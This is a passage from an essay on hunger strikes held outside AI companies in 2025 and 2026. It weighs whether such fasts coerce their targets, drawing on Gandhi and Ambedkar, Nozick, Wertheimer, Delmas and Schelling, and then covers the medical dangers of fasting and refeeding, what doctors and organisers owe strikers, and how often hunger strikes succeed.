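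Ambedkar later called Gandhi's fast the "worst form of coercion against a helpless people". Biswas, in *When Gandhi and Ambedkar came together to settle the Dalit question*, objects to the idea that Gandhi blackmailed Ambedkar and sees the talks as a negotiation. The pact's terms partly support this view, because they reserved 148 seats for the Depressed Classes, about twice as many as MacDonald had offered. But Depressed Classes voters would now choose only the shortlist for each seat, and the whole electorate would choose the winner.

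In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables*, Ambedkar (1945) calls the fast an "extreme form of coercion", but also says that it failed and that Gandhi had to sign a pact conceding the untouchables' demands. These claims are not entirely consistent, but he may have meant that Gandhi tried to coerce him and got less than he wanted. Someone can bargain well after being forced to negotiate, so the extra seats don't show that Ambedkar was free to refuse.

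### Fasting to reform and fasting to extort

In a 1924 passage in *Fasting in Satyagraha* (*satyagraha* was his name for non-violent resistance), Gandhi says that one may fast only against "a lover, not to extort rights but to reform him". His example is a son who fasts because his parent drinks. He thought that fasting against a tyrant would be a kind of violence. He would not fast to reform General Dyer, whose troops had killed hundreds of unarmed Indians at Amritsar in 1919, because Dyer regarded him as an enemy. According to Inquest, Gandhi condemned the hunger strikes of the British suffragettes and the Irish republicans as coercive and tantamount to blackmail.

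Gandhi's fast of 1932 looks illegitimate by this test. He wanted MacDonald, who was no lover of his, to change a constitutional decision. Gandhi could say that he was appealing to the Hindus who revered him, and his request to publish the letters fits that. But the person who had to give something up was Ambedkar, who didn't revere him either.

Gandhi had faced the same difficulty in 1918, when he fasted to strengthen the resolve of striking textile workers in Ahmedabad. He later wrote that he could only plead with the mill-owners, because fasting against them would amount to coercion, but that he knew his fast would put pressure on them anyway. He told them they did not need to give way, and they settled after three days. This is a closer precedent for the AI strikes than the prison cases are, because the mill-owners ran private businesses and did not hold Gandhi in custody.

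The test has a deeper problem, which is that a fast most hurts the people who love the person fasting. A son's hunger would distress his father far more than Gandhi's would have distressed Dyer, so the father is more likely to give in without changing his mind. Gandhi wrote in 1947 that people might act against their will to save a loved one, but he thought one had to accept that danger. It is more useful to ask what happens when the fast ends. If the father starts drinking again as soon as his son eats, the son has coerced him without reforming him.

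In *My Fasts*, Gandhi says that anyone who thinks a fast has a selfish or base aim should refuse to yield, even if the person fasting dies. He thought that if people made a habit of this, such fasts would no longer coerce anyone. But this leaves the target to decide which aims are base, and most targets think badly of the demands made on them.

### Threats and entitlements

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how a threat differs from an offer. Roughly, refusing a threat leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and accepting an offer leaves them better off. But it is hard to decide what "otherwise" means. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him, and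 "threat" seems the better description.

Alan Wertheimer developed this into two tests in his book *Coercion* (1987). The first is whether the proposal would leave the target worse off than they have a right to be. The second is whether the target has any acceptable alternative to giving in. A mugger coerces his victim by both tests, because the victim has a right to keep both his wallet and his life, and he can't reasonably choose to be shot.

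"I will starve unless you act" is an unusual threat, because the person making it is the one who gets hurt. The company might still lose customers and staff, and its managers might feel guilty. But a company has no right to good publicity, and a striker is normally free to refuse food. On the first test, then, Anthropic was not entitled to most of what it stood to lose from Reichstadter's fast.

Blackmail makes this less clear. A blackmailer who threatens to reveal an affair may be threatening something he is free to do, yet most people think he wrongs his victim by demanding money for his silence. Consumer boycotts have the same structure, but few people object to them. Customers threaten to stop buying, which they are free to do, unless a company changes its behaviour. The difference seems to lie in the demand, since the blackmailer wants money for himself and boycotters usually want the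 company to stop harming somebody.

The demand matters in hunger strikes too. If a man told a woman he would starve unless she married him, he would be trying to penalize a choice that is hers alone. A company's decision to build a technology that might kill people who never agreed to the risk is much less private. So a fast against it is closer to a boycott than to the marriage threat, at least if the danger is credible.

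The second test is easier to apply. Anthropic and DeepMind had an acceptable alternative in 2025, which was to carry on as usual, and they took it. Ambedkar had no acceptable alternative. The government had promised his people separate seats, and he had good reason to expect Gandhi's followers to punish his people if he insisted on keeping the seats. Gandhi's fast coerced him by both of Wertheimer's tests, even though Gandhi, like Reichstadter, threatened to harm only himself.

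A striker's death would have made it harder for the companies to refuse, but they would still have had an acceptable alternative to shutting down their research. If the demand had been much smaller, such as a meeting, they might have had no acceptable alternative, but only because any decent person would rather talk for an hour than watch somebody die. That looks more like ordinary moral pressure than coercion.

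### Coercion that may be justified

Delmas reaches a different answer, partly because she uses "coercion" more broadly. Coercing someone can simply mean constraining their choices, whether rightly or wrongly. A hunger striker does this by giving the authorities a new reason to act. She writes that the striker, unlike a mugger who threatens to kill you, demands "your money or my life". The threat works in prison because the authorities have a duty to keep the striker alive, and starvation makes that duty hard to fulfil.

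Delmas compares the prison hunger strike with the labour strike. Striking workers undermine their employer's ability to make a profit, and prisoners on hunger strike undermine the prison's ability to keep order and care for them. Reichstadter could not put either kind of pressure on Anthropic, because he was neither its employee nor its prisoner. Delmas thinks that people outside prison need only the ordinary right to protest, not a separate right to hunger strike. Her argument therefore gives little support to the AI hunger strikes as a last resort, but it also suggests that the strikers had little power to coerce the labs.

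Delmas's suggestion about when such pressure is justified applies more easily outside prison. The pressure may be justified if it gives the authorities a further reason to do what they should already be doing, such as providing decent healthcare. It presumably isn't justified if the striker wants something they shouldn't have to provide. Delmas mentions Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, who went on hunger strike for a better PlayStation and more adult games. She thinks even he should not be punished for fasting, but the prison need not give him the games.

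Callender's demand for a warning label meets this standard fairly well, since Anthropic had already told investors about the same danger and arguably owes its customers the same warning. Reichstadter's demand for a halt meets it only if the danger is roughly as bad as he believes, so judging whether he was justified in pressing for it requires a view on how dangerous AI is.

The political theorist Guy Aitchison also treats coercion as only part of what a hunger striker does. In Faculti's *Fragility as strength* (2022), an interview about his article, he discusses the communicative, coercive and expressive roles of hunger strikes. A fast can play some of these roles without playing the others. Shadrach's YouTube fast communicated his fear of superintelligence and expressed how strongly he felt it, but it put no noticeable pressure on Washington or Beijing.

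In *Domination and Disobedience*, Aitchison challenges the common liberal view that protesters in a democracy may persuade but not coerce. On that view, coercion overrides the majority and disrespects fellow citizens. Aitchison objects that power and material interests can distort public debate, so a rule that allows only persuasion may favour those who are already powerful.

This objection applies well to a man with a chalkboard outside a company that was worth $183 billion. The appeal to majority rule is also weaker here than in most cases of civil disobedience, because no electorate decided that Anthropic should train more powerful models. But a striker who wanted the company to abandon its safety testing could also point to its wealth and influence. Unequal power may justify some pressure on companies, but we need other grounds for deciding which demands deserve it.

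### When a company would give in

The economist Thomas Schelling studied threats as a form of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He observed that someone who wants to compel an opponent to act, rather than deter him, often has to start doing the harm and promise to stop once the opponent complies. A hunger striker does this from the first missed meal. Schelling also explained how a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out. Two countries in a crisis may both want to avoid war, but each can frighten the other by raising the chance that events get out of control. Similarly, a hunger striker can exert pressure without intending to die, as long as his body might fail before he decides to stop.

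A simple model shows when a target that cares only about its own losses would concede. It gives in if

*p* × *L* > *C* + *I*

Here *p* is the chance that the striker persists until he comes to serious harm. The target would lose *L* if that happened, *C* by meeting the demand, and *I* from the further strikes that a concession would encourage.

Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *L* is 100, so the expected loss from refusing is 5. The target then refuses a demand if granting it means a loss of 20, but grants one if the loss is 3 and imitators would add less than 2. If it expects even one imitator to win a concession of the same size, the loss from granting the smaller demand rises to 6, and it refuses both.

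Governments often argue that giving in to one hunger striker will encourage others. Delmas quotes an Australian immigration minister who said that if he gave in to "emotional blackmail" by one asylum seeker, hundreds or thousands of others would stop eating the next day. Papers Past's *Threat Repeated*, a newspaper report from November 1932, describes Gandhi threatening even after the Poona Pact to resume his fast unless Hindus carried out the agreement. He also threatened to join Kelappan, who had fasted to open a temple in Kerala to untouchables. This is weak evidence for the minister's view, because Gandhi was repeating his own successful tactic and the minister was worried about other people copying it.

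For the AI strikes, if one unit is $10 million, an *L* of 100 means a death outside the building would cost the company $1 billion, mostly in lost business and staff. All the costs in the table are invented, and they leave out any cost from imitators.

| Demand | Cost to the company | If the chance of harm is 5% (expected loss 5) | If harm is certain (loss 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral halt | 9,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
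| Conditional pause, with a 1% chance that rivals join | 13 | Refuse | Grant |
| Conditional pause, with a 0.1% chance that rivals join | 4 | Grant | Grant |
| Warning label | 10 | Refuse | Grant |
| Meeting with the chief executive | 0.1 | Grant | Grant |

The figure for a unilateral halt is based on the assumption that halting would destroy about half of Anthropic's September 2025 value. No plausible change to the other numbers would make the company agree to halt. Reichstadter couldn't have won a halt by being more willing to die, because even certain death would have cost the company about a ninetieth as much as a halt.

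For the conditional pause, the model assigns a penalty of 3 to making the promise, for embarrassment and awkward conversations with shareholders, and another 1,000 to a joint halt if it happened. Perversely, a company is therefore most willing to make the promise when it is confident that its rivals won't join, because then it will never have to keep its word. Trazzi might have won the statement he wanted from Hassabis because it would probably never bind DeepMind.

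A striker could win a warning label if the company believed him. If the label drove away $100 million worth of customers, the company would give in only once the chance of serious harm exceeded 10 per cent. Callender has probably put his own chance of serious harm well below that by publishing health limits at which he will stop. The limits are a good idea for his sake, but Anthropic can also infer from them that it can probably wait.

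The model is wrong about the meeting, or at least incomplete, because Anthropic never granted one, though it would have given up almost nothing by doing so. Anthropic may have worried about encouraging imitators, a risk the table leaves out, or its managers may have correctly expected Reichstadter to stop in time.

The model also leaves out the embarrassment of having a hunger striker at the door each day, whether or not he comes to harm. Sheremet had promised to leave after three weeks at most, so DeepMind had little reason to fear that he would die. If his presence did 0.1 of damage a day, the total over 21 days would be 2.1, and DeepMind might have made a very small concession to get him to leave. But a protester who sat there with a placard and kept eating could do some of the same damage.

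The size of *L* depends partly on how much people at the company care, which was one of Trazzi's reasons for favouring Anthropic as a target. A hunger strike therefore puts the most pressure on more conscientious companies, and a company with callous managers can safely ignore it.

### The empty threat

Before Trazzi began his hunger strike, one LessWrong commenter told him in person that DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. If he did die, the commenter argued, he would make the world worse, because he could do more good alive. The commenter didn't expect Trazzi to starve himself to the point of serious harm, but thought this made the threat empty.

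Schelling's usual advice to someone with an empty threat is to make it hard to back down. A negotiator, for example, may gain by publicly promising his supporters that he will never accept less than a certain sum. A hunger striker can vow to continue until he wins, or join a group whose members would feel betrayed if he quit. But unless he is very ill, he can always change his mind and eat again. The other way to make the threat more credible is to become more likely to die, which would be terrible advice.

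Breaking a vow to fast can also make later threats less credible. Gandhi said he would fast to death if the trustee of the Guruvayur temple in Kerala did not open it to untouchables by a certain date. The temple stayed closed, but Gandhi put off the fast while legislators considered a bill on temple entry. In his 1945 book, Ambedkar pointed out that the temple was still closed and Gandhi still had not fasted, and used this as evidence that Gandhi had never been in earnest. Reichstadter's decision to stop after 30 days was surely right, but it may have made the next striker's threat less frightening, because by the time Callender arrived, Anthropic's managers had already seen one indefinite fast end with the striker going home.

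The dilemma does leave out accidents. Trazzi did not intend to die, but he fainted on his seventh day, and a worse fall could have injured him badly. This fits Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. But the chance of serious harm was small in so short a fast, and a striker can reduce it further by setting sensible limits and having medical help.

Trazzi's defenders replied more convincingly that the strikes were never mainly an attempt to coerce anyone. One commenter in the thread argued that hunger strikes are about publicity and symbolism rather than immediate material gains, and another that the risk of extinction had to become something people could discuss in ordinary politics. Machin (2023) supports this broader view in *Performances of Death*, using the suffragette Marion Wallace-Dunlop's hunger strike to argue that the tactic can draw attention and strengthen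 a new political identity as well as put moral pressure on an opponent.

If the aim is publicity, the striker doesn't have to be willing to die. He needs reporters to turn up, and they came to see Trazzi within days. Promising to stop in time may reduce the attention he gets, since people follow an open-ended fast partly to see whether the person will survive. But he can still get publicity, whereas the promise would make the protest pointless if its whole purpose were to frighten DeepMind.

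This reply also weakens the charge of coercion, because a striker who doesn't expect the company to give in is using the demand to explain what he is worried about. But explaining a worry is hard to separate from applying pressure. Another commenter suggested that the campaign needed only one chief executive to answer the strikers, since the others would then look villainous for saying nothing. This would use publicity as pressure, but it had no chance to work in 2025 because neither company responded.

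### Making the target a villain

Mikhail Samin, who started the thread, also objected that a hunger strike was a poor tool for anyone who didn't want the public to see its target as a villain. Most protesters say a decision is bad and ask for its reversal, he argued, but a hunger striker makes the target appear to have decided that someone should suffer or die. Trazzi answered that he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain. He had asked for a statement he thought reasonable, given what Hassabis had already said about the risks.

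Another commenter asked Samin whether any form of protest avoids implying that the target is doing something wrong. Accusing someone of causing human extinction will make them look like a villain, however politely the protester does it. A third commenter saw no problem in principle with calling people evil if they are. He thought some AI executives were pursuing status and profit without properly checking whether their work might kill everyone, though he considered this less likely of Hassabis and Amodei than of others.

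Samin is right that a hunger strike adds a second accusation to the one every protest makes. Someone with a placard outside Anthropic accuses Amodei of building something dangerous. A hunger striker also accuses him of letting a man starve, and the striker created the situation that makes this accusation possible. Samin added that the public would learn little from the strike about whether chief executives had checked the safety of their products. One commenter replied that it might at most show that executives who don't even comment lack empathy.

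Whether the second accusation is fair depends on the demand. An executive who won't spend an hour with a man on his twentieth day without food seems rather cold, unless he has good reason to think that a meeting would start a series of fasts. It wouldn't be cold to refuse to close his company for the same man, because no sensible person would expect him to agree. Because Trazzi's request was narrow, criticising Hassabis for his silence was fairer than criticising Amodei for refusing to halt would have been.

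The public may not make that distinction. In 1932 Gandhi's followers blamed Ambedkar for Gandhi's failing health, though Ambedkar was defending a voting safeguard for some of the poorest people in India. They were angry mainly because they loved Gandhi, and their anger was not evidence that Ambedkar was wrong about the safeguard.

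## What fasting does to the body and what is owed to the striker

A hunger striker who only wants publicity has no reason to come close to death, but he can still seriously harm himself. Some dangers of fasting appear weeks before starvation kills, and one of the worst appears when he starts eating again.

### Fuel, muscle and vitamins

For roughly the first day without food, the body gets much of its energy from glucose stored in the liver. After that, according to *Incidence and Impact of Refeeding Syndrome*, a study of patients in an Italian hospital, the body releases less insulin, the hormone that helps cells take up sugar, and more glucagon, which has the opposite effect. It then burns its own fat and protein. Fat supplies most of the energy, which is why people can survive for weeks. But the body still needs some glucose and makes part of it from protein, so a striker loses muscle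 from the first days, and faster once fat runs low.

Malnutrition can shrink the heart, which is a muscle. Doctors believed the heart was spared until wartime experiments on conscientious objectors who had agreed to lose a set share of their weight, according to *Nutritional Rehabilitation*, a guide to feeding patients with anorexia. The men's blood pressure fell, and X-rays showed that their hearts had shrunk. They resemble the AI strikers more than most prisoners do, because they were healthy volunteers acting on principle. However, they ate a reduced diet for months instead of nothing at all, and researchers were watching them.

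Some of the damage comes from a lack of vitamins. The brain needs thiamine (vitamin B1), and the body's reserves last about 18 days, according to *Wernicke's Encephalopathy Following 40 Days of Water‐Only Fasting*. The patient in that report developed Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder whose typical signs are confusion, unsteady walking and abnormal eye movements. *Thirty Days without a Bite* describes the same illness in a 36-year-old man with schizophrenia who had eaten nothing for 30 days. About 85 per cent of people with Wernicke's are left with lasting changes in memory or behaviour. Most of them became ill through heavy drinking, so that figure may be too high for someone who was well nourished before a fast.

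According to the report on the 40-day fast, only two earlier cases after water-only fasting had been published. The illness may be rare in such fasts, or doctors may often miss it, since only a third of patients show all three signs. Single cases show that a month without food can injure the brain, but a striker can't estimate the risk from them.

*Providing health care in politically charged contexts* says fasting can also cause amnesia, delusions and psychotic episodes, any of which can impair a striker's ability to make decisions. It also says that only a few studies have followed strikers for long afterwards. Those studies mention kidney failure, inflammation of the bowel and post-traumatic stress disorder. It is hard to know how much of the post-traumatic stress to blame on hunger, because many of the strikers studied were in prison, which can itself be traumatic.

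### Why eating again is dangerous

Refeeding syndrome is a dangerous shift in the body's salts and fluids when a starved person starts to eat. During the fast, the cells lose phosphate, potassium and magnesium, although a blood test may still look normal. Food, especially carbohydrate, makes the cells take up sugar and start building new stores of energy and protein. To do this, they draw the same minerals from the blood, where levels can fall suddenly. The body also uses up thiamine and retains salt and water. *Management of Refeeding Syndrome in Medical Inpatients* (Reber, Friedli and colleagues, 2019) lists organ failure and an irregular heartbeat among the results. A heart that has already lost muscle is less able to cope with these changes.

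*One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* recounts how, at the end of the Second World War, survivors of Nazi camps sickened and died after their rescuers fed them quickly, and how many physicians could not at first understand why. Mehanna, Nankivell and colleagues (2009), in *Refeeding syndrome*, call this reaction to feeding potentially fatal but preventable, and say that hospital staff commonly overlook it.

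Nobody can give a healthy hunger striker a useful figure for the risk. The Italian study cites a review of 35 observational studies in which between 0 and 62 per cent of patients developed the syndrome. The range is presumably so wide because the studies used different definitions and covered different patients, many of whom were already ill. British clinical guidance puts anyone who has eaten little or nothing for more than ten days at high risk. By that standard, Sheremet, Shadrach and Reichstadter all needed medical supervision when they stopped, and Callender was about to pass ten days on 2 December.

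A striker outside Anthropic can go home and eat whenever he likes, but eating again after a long fast is itself dangerous. If the company gave in on day 50, he would still be at risk for several days. The worst case may be a man who feels ashamed of giving up, slips away from his supporters and eats a large meal alone.

### The deaths of 1981

The best-known evidence on how long people survive without food comes from the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, where ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in 1981. Integritas Healthcare, a British company, reports that all ten were under 30 and died after 46 to 73 days. The Irish Times' *Health of Palestine Action hunger strikers in UK deteriorating, supporters say* (2026) puts several of the deaths between days 59 and 61. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days. Thirteen other strikers survived after they needed emergency treatment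 or their families stepped in, including one who had gone 70 days without food.

Ten of the 23 strikers died, but that 43 per cent isn't the chance of dying on a hunger strike, because the survivors stopped at different points and most of them would presumably have died if nobody had intervened. One man died on day 46 while another was still alive on day 70, so a striker can't work out his own limit from the average.

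Nobody in the Maze died before day 46, but the group was too small to show that a 30-day fast is safe. Even if all 23 men had reached day 30 and each had faced a 12 per cent risk of dying by then, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of seeing no deaths. The record does make it very unlikely that most healthy young men would die within a month, but it doesn't rule out a smaller risk that would still be serious.

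A free adult starves in much the same way as a prisoner. He is probably more likely to stop early, because food is always within reach and he has no jailers to fight. But he also lacks the nurses who can check on a prisoner at night.

### The British prison strikes of 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes from British prisoners awaiting trial over alleged break-ins and damage on behalf of Palestine Action, a group the government later banned under terrorism law. They began a hunger strike on 2 November 2025. The Irish Times reports that by early January Kamran Ahmed, 28, was on day 58 and had intermittent hearing loss, while Heba Muraisi, 31, was on day 65 and had muscle spasms and trouble breathing. According to The Independent's *Palestinian Action hunger striker ‘deteriorating’ after losing 10kg in 69 day protest*, Ahmed went to hospital for the sixth time a day later with a heart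 complication, and Muraisi soon found it hard to think clearly.

Most of these details reached reporters through friends, supporters and doctors who sympathised with the families. All of them wanted ministers to act, so they had a reason to stress the danger. But James Timpson, the prisons minister, confirmed that several strikers had needed hospital treatment, although he had good reason to play the danger down.

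Some strikers stopped after 73 days, as long as the longest fatal fast in the Maze. The Independent's *Palestine Action activist could die ‘within days’ after starting new thirst strike* reports a campaign group's claim that several of them then had symptoms of refeeding syndrome. David Nicholl, a neurologist who has studied prison hunger strikes, had already called refeeding syndrome the biggest immediate risk, and warned that strikers could suffer permanent harm or die even if they stopped at once. James Smith, an emergency doctor, told The Irish Times that medical progress since 1981 probably explained why nothing catastrophic had happened yet, but that the strikers' bodies were "breaking down as we speak".

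Doctors and journalists give different estimates of when a fast becomes critical. Smith puts it at three weeks. Prospect's *Dissidence and Protest* says that damage to the brain and organs can become irreversible on day 35, and that there is a real risk of death by day 45. Marya, a doctor, says in *Hunger Strike Basic Guidelines* that the danger of death rises after six weeks in people who were healthy at the start, and warns that an infection can kill a malnourished person much sooner. These are rules of thumb, and they may not conflict much, since "critical" can mean either lasting damage or death, but none of them would make day 40 a safe target.

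Timpson also said that British prisons had averaged more than 200 hunger strikes a year over five years. According to *Hunger strike among detainees*, a guide for doctors, strikers are rarely in a severe condition. This is consistent with the alarming reports from January, because most prisoners who refuse food start eating again long before day 60. The average hunger strike is therefore not very dangerous, but somebody who plans an unusually long one faces more danger.

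Students who went on hunger strike at Stanford University are a closer comparison to the AI strikers, since they were free to leave. KQED's *As Stanford Hunger Strike Over Gaza Ends* reports that about a dozen at a time went without food for about a week. Some lasted at least ten days, but others had to stop early because of what a health professional supporting them called severe effects, so even a short fast can harm young volunteers.

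### How the AI fasts compare

Trazzi fainted within a week of starting his fast, though Marya writes that young, well-nourished people generally tolerate the first week, and at 29 he fitted that description well enough. Fainting so early has more to do with low blood pressure and lost salt and water than with starvation. Most people recover quickly, and the main danger is hitting their head on the pavement.

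*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes Reichstadter's 30-day fast on vitamins and electrolytes, which gave him no protein and practically no energy, so he must have lost muscle throughout. He passed the three-week point at which Smith becomes alarmed but did not reach Prospect's day 35. He was 45, at least 15 years older than any of the men who died in the Maze, so their survival times are an uncertain guide to his. He said his body was starting to shut down, but this was not a diagnosis. He was protesting at OpenAI again two months later and fasted again the following September, so he can't have suffered any very disabling injury, though subtler damage is possible.

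Callender is proposing something considerably more dangerous. He has talked of fasting for 40 days, which would bring him within a week of the shortest fatal fast of 1981. He is 22, which should help, and he has addressed the risk of dying in comments quoted by Pho. He has also set health limits, which, Davis reports, he calls "statistics".

Those limits are clearly better than none. How much they protect him depends on the figures he has chosen, which neither Davis nor TechSpot gives, and on who checks them. Weight falls gradually and is easy to measure, but a dangerous heart rhythm can start without warning. A limit is also less useful if only the striker can enforce it, because fasting may impair his judgement.

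### What doctors owe a striker

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta asks doctors to check a hunger striker's capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the consequences of refusing food. A mental disorder is relevant to that assessment if it undermines this ability, but an unpopular political belief is not.

The striker must also choose freely. The declaration says that a decision lacks moral force if it results from threats, coercion or peer pressure, and that these can come from relatives or fellow strikers. Doctors should therefore talk to each striker alone. They may not put undue pressure on him to stop, or make treatment depend on his stopping.

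When a striker can no longer speak for himself, doctors should generally respect any refusal of treatment he made while competent, well informed and under no pressure, even if he will die. They can override it if the situation has changed radically since he lost capacity, presumably including if the target granted his demand while he was unconscious. If he left no instructions, they should act in his best interests, taking into account what they know of his wishes and values.

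*The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes (2017)* contrasts the declaration's absolute ban on force-feeding competent strikers with a European Court of Human Rights ruling that force-feeding to save a life is compatible with the state's duty to protect life. Force-feeding also carries medical risks. Johannes Wier Stichting (2014), a Dutch group that campaigns on medicine and human rights, blames some cases of brain damage among Turkish strikers on doctors who force-fed them badly and without thiamine.

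A man fasting outside an office block in San Francisco is unlikely to be force-fed, but he might collapse and a stranger might call an ambulance. Callender's health limits and Shadrach's repeated statements that he would not fast to death would then be good evidence that they wanted treatment. Reichstadter's promise to continue indefinitely was more ambiguous. Reading a slogan on a chalkboard as a refusal of medical care would be a serious mistake, so a striker who wants to live should say so clearly in advance.

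### Distress or judgement

Some people who see a man starving himself over a danger that hasn't happened yet will suspect that he is ill. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* described something close to delusional self-harm, but admitted having no good way to tell this apart from legitimate protest. The worry is fair, because someone who expects the world to end soon may well be desperate, and a fast could give a suicidal person a respectable reason to stop eating.

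Justice Health NSW's *Hunger Strikes* (2022), a policy for health staff in Australian prisons, distinguishes people who refuse food as a protest from those who don't eat because of an eating disorder, a physical symptom or serious mental illness. Reyes (1998) warns in *Medical and Ethical Aspects of Hunger Strikes in Custody* that prisoners refuse food for various reasons and are not always genuine hunger strikers. Doctors from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) check for mental illness because it would cast doubt on whether the choice to fast was voluntary and informed.

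These categories can overlap. A depressed person can hold a well-founded political belief, and a prisoner with a real grievance can become suicidal. Staff at Brook House, a British immigration removal centre, mistakenly saw only the protest. The Brook House Inquiry's *Food and fluid refusal* explains that the rules required a medical appointment for anyone who refused food for over 24 hours, partly to look for undiagnosed mental illness. The public inquiry received records of about 60 people who had refused food or fluids. It found that staff did not routinely consider the safeguards for people at risk of suicide, and one witness said staff reinterpreted symptoms of mental illness as bad behaviour. The inquiry concluded that vulnerable people had deteriorated as a result.

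Onlookers are wrong to treat an alarming belief about AI as a symptom of mental illness. Senior researchers and several chief executives have said that AI might kill everyone, so agreeing with them isn't a sign of delusion. A striker may be wrong about the probability, or about whether a fast will help, but healthy people often make such mistakes.

The usual reply to the charge of suicide is that a striker wants his demand met so that he can end the strike and go on living. The World Medical Association agrees that hunger strikers rarely wish to die, though some are prepared to. A stopping rule strengthens this reply, because a person who wanted to die would have little use for one. Strikers' behaviour when they reach the limit is even better evidence. Trazzi collapsed, listened to two doctors and ate, which is consistent with exercising judgement.

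This doesn't settle the matter for a long fast. A striker may be lucid when he writes his rules and confused by the time they apply. He may also change them, as Shadrach did when he raised his minimum. Extending a fast that seems to be going well isn't irrational, but someone who was gradually losing his sense of danger would do the same. That is a good reason for a doctor to assess a striker more than once. No public account describes such an assessment of any of the AI strikers, and strangers can't make one by reading their posts.

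### What organisers and supporters owe

In the street, looking after a striker falls mostly on his friends. How much people owe him should depend on their part in the fast. A group that recruits strikers and uses their photographs to raise money has taken on far more responsibility than a passer-by who stops to chat, although anybody who sees a striker collapse should call for help.

Organisers should first be honest with volunteers about the risks, including those of refeeding, and about the fast's chance of success. They should also turn some volunteers away. Lewie Chiaramello, one of the British prisoners, has type 1 diabetes and fasted only every other day, which could still be very dangerous for him. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, the 71-year-old who considered joining Reichstadter, had the right to decide for herself, but a responsible organiser would have urged her to support him in another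 way.

Supporters can also create pressure without meaning to. In the video call that The San Francisco Standard witnessed, Reichstadter urged Sheremet to stay strong and Sheremet told him to keep it up. This was kind, and both men obviously needed encouragement in something so lonely and unpleasant, but it is harder to tell someone that you want to stop when he has just praised you for carrying on. A fellow striker who gives advice on what to take, as Reichstadter did, is a poor substitute for a doctor because he lacks the training and may feel let down if the other man eats.

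A doctor who shares the cause has a milder version of the same problem. The declaration says that a prison doctor's first loyalty is to the patient, not the employer. By the same reasoning, a campaign's doctor should be willing to tell a striker to stop fasting, even the day before a press conference.

Organisers therefore face a conflict, because a threat is stronger when it is hard to back down, but a striker's friends should make stopping as easy as possible. They could agree with him beforehand that he can stop on any day without giving a reason, and choose someone he trusts to call an ambulance if he can't decide for himself. These arrangements do little harm to a campaign that wants attention. But if a campaign needs the company to believe the striker will die, it has an interest in his being in danger, so someone else should look after him.

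Trazzi ended his fast well, thanking his supporters and saying that the movement would continue without it. Strikers still need their supporters after such an announcement, because the first days of eating can be dangerous and reporters have usually left by then.

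## How often hunger strikes have succeeded

Organisers who want to tell volunteers honestly how likely a fast is to succeed will probably come across the figure that about three-quarters of hunger strikers get at least part of what they want. This figure comes from news reports, mostly about prisoners, and it includes strikes that won only a very small concession. It is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of a hunger strike outside an AI company.

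### A century of strikes in the newspapers

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) drew on reports of hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It found that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful" against governments. People tended to use the tactic when they had little power and few other political openings.

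Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013) gives more exact figures, presumably from the same data. Nearly 70 per cent of the strikes took place in prison, and the vast majority targeted government bodies. Six per cent of strikers died. Nearly 76 per cent of strikers got at least some of what they wanted. Protesters called off about three-quarters of the strikes voluntarily, usually because the authorities had met their demands to some extent.

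"At least some" covers very different outcomes. The Nation's *Starving for Justice* (2013) describes a fast against solitary confinement that some 30,000 Californian prisoners joined. After forty days only dozens were still fasting, and they stopped when two state legislators promised to hold a hearing. That same year, Yemen released 17 of 22 prisoners on hunger strike. A researcher could reasonably count both as partial successes.

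A concession can also follow a strike without resulting from it. CAGE International's *Palestinian prisoners force concessions as hunger strikes end* quotes a campaigner's claim that the British prison strikes of 2025 and 2026 made the government drop a £2 billion contract with the arms company Elbit Systems. The campaigner supported the strikers, and governments choose suppliers for many reasons, so the timing alone does not show that the strikes caused the decision.

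Prison strikes also dominate the average. If all of them had won something, the overall rate would be 76 per cent even if only 20 per cent of the other strikes had. If prison strikes did no better than the rest, the rate outside prison would also be 76 per cent. The figures are consistent with both possibilities. Strikes against private companies can only be a small part of the total.

### What the newspapers miss

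Reporters never hear about most hunger strikes. British prisons alone have recently averaged more than 200 a year. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) uses the medical records of New Jersey's state prisons instead of news reports. The records show 292 hunger strikes between January 2005 and September 2015, of which 71 per cent lasted three days or less. The median was two days, but a few very long strikes, the kind most likely to get into a newspaper, raised the average to ten.

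Even official counts depend on how many days of refusing food qualify as a hunger strike. According to Delmas, American prisons generally start recording after three days and French prisons after seven. Most of the New Jersey strikes were too short to appear in a French count.

Death rates show how large the distortion might be. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, a project outline by Michael Biggs on the University of Oxford's website, estimates that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike in those years. Six died, whereas Scanlan's rate of 6 per cent would have meant about 600 deaths. The Irish strikes were often short, which explains some of the gap, but newspapers also pay far more attention to a hunger strike when somebody dies.

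It is harder to tell whether the reported success rate is too high or too low. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 strikes win something, and that newspapers report 10 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. A researcher would then find 40 successes and 12 failures, and conclude that 77 per cent of strikes succeed when the true figure is 40 per cent. But newspapers may also miss many easy wins, because a prison governor who settles a complaint on the second day has no reason to tell a reporter.

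A newer dataset has the same weakness. Hagesæter's master's thesis, *Achieving justice by starvation* (University of Bergen, 2014), sorted hunger strikes reported in the media into four outcomes: concession, surrender, death and forced end. It then estimated how features of the strike and of the country's politics affected the likelihood of each. Coalition governments were more likely to concede, and states seemed to learn from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Strikers also had a slightly better chance of a concession in countries that were not democracies. This surprising result could be partly due to the reporting, since failed strikes in dictatorships may go unreported.

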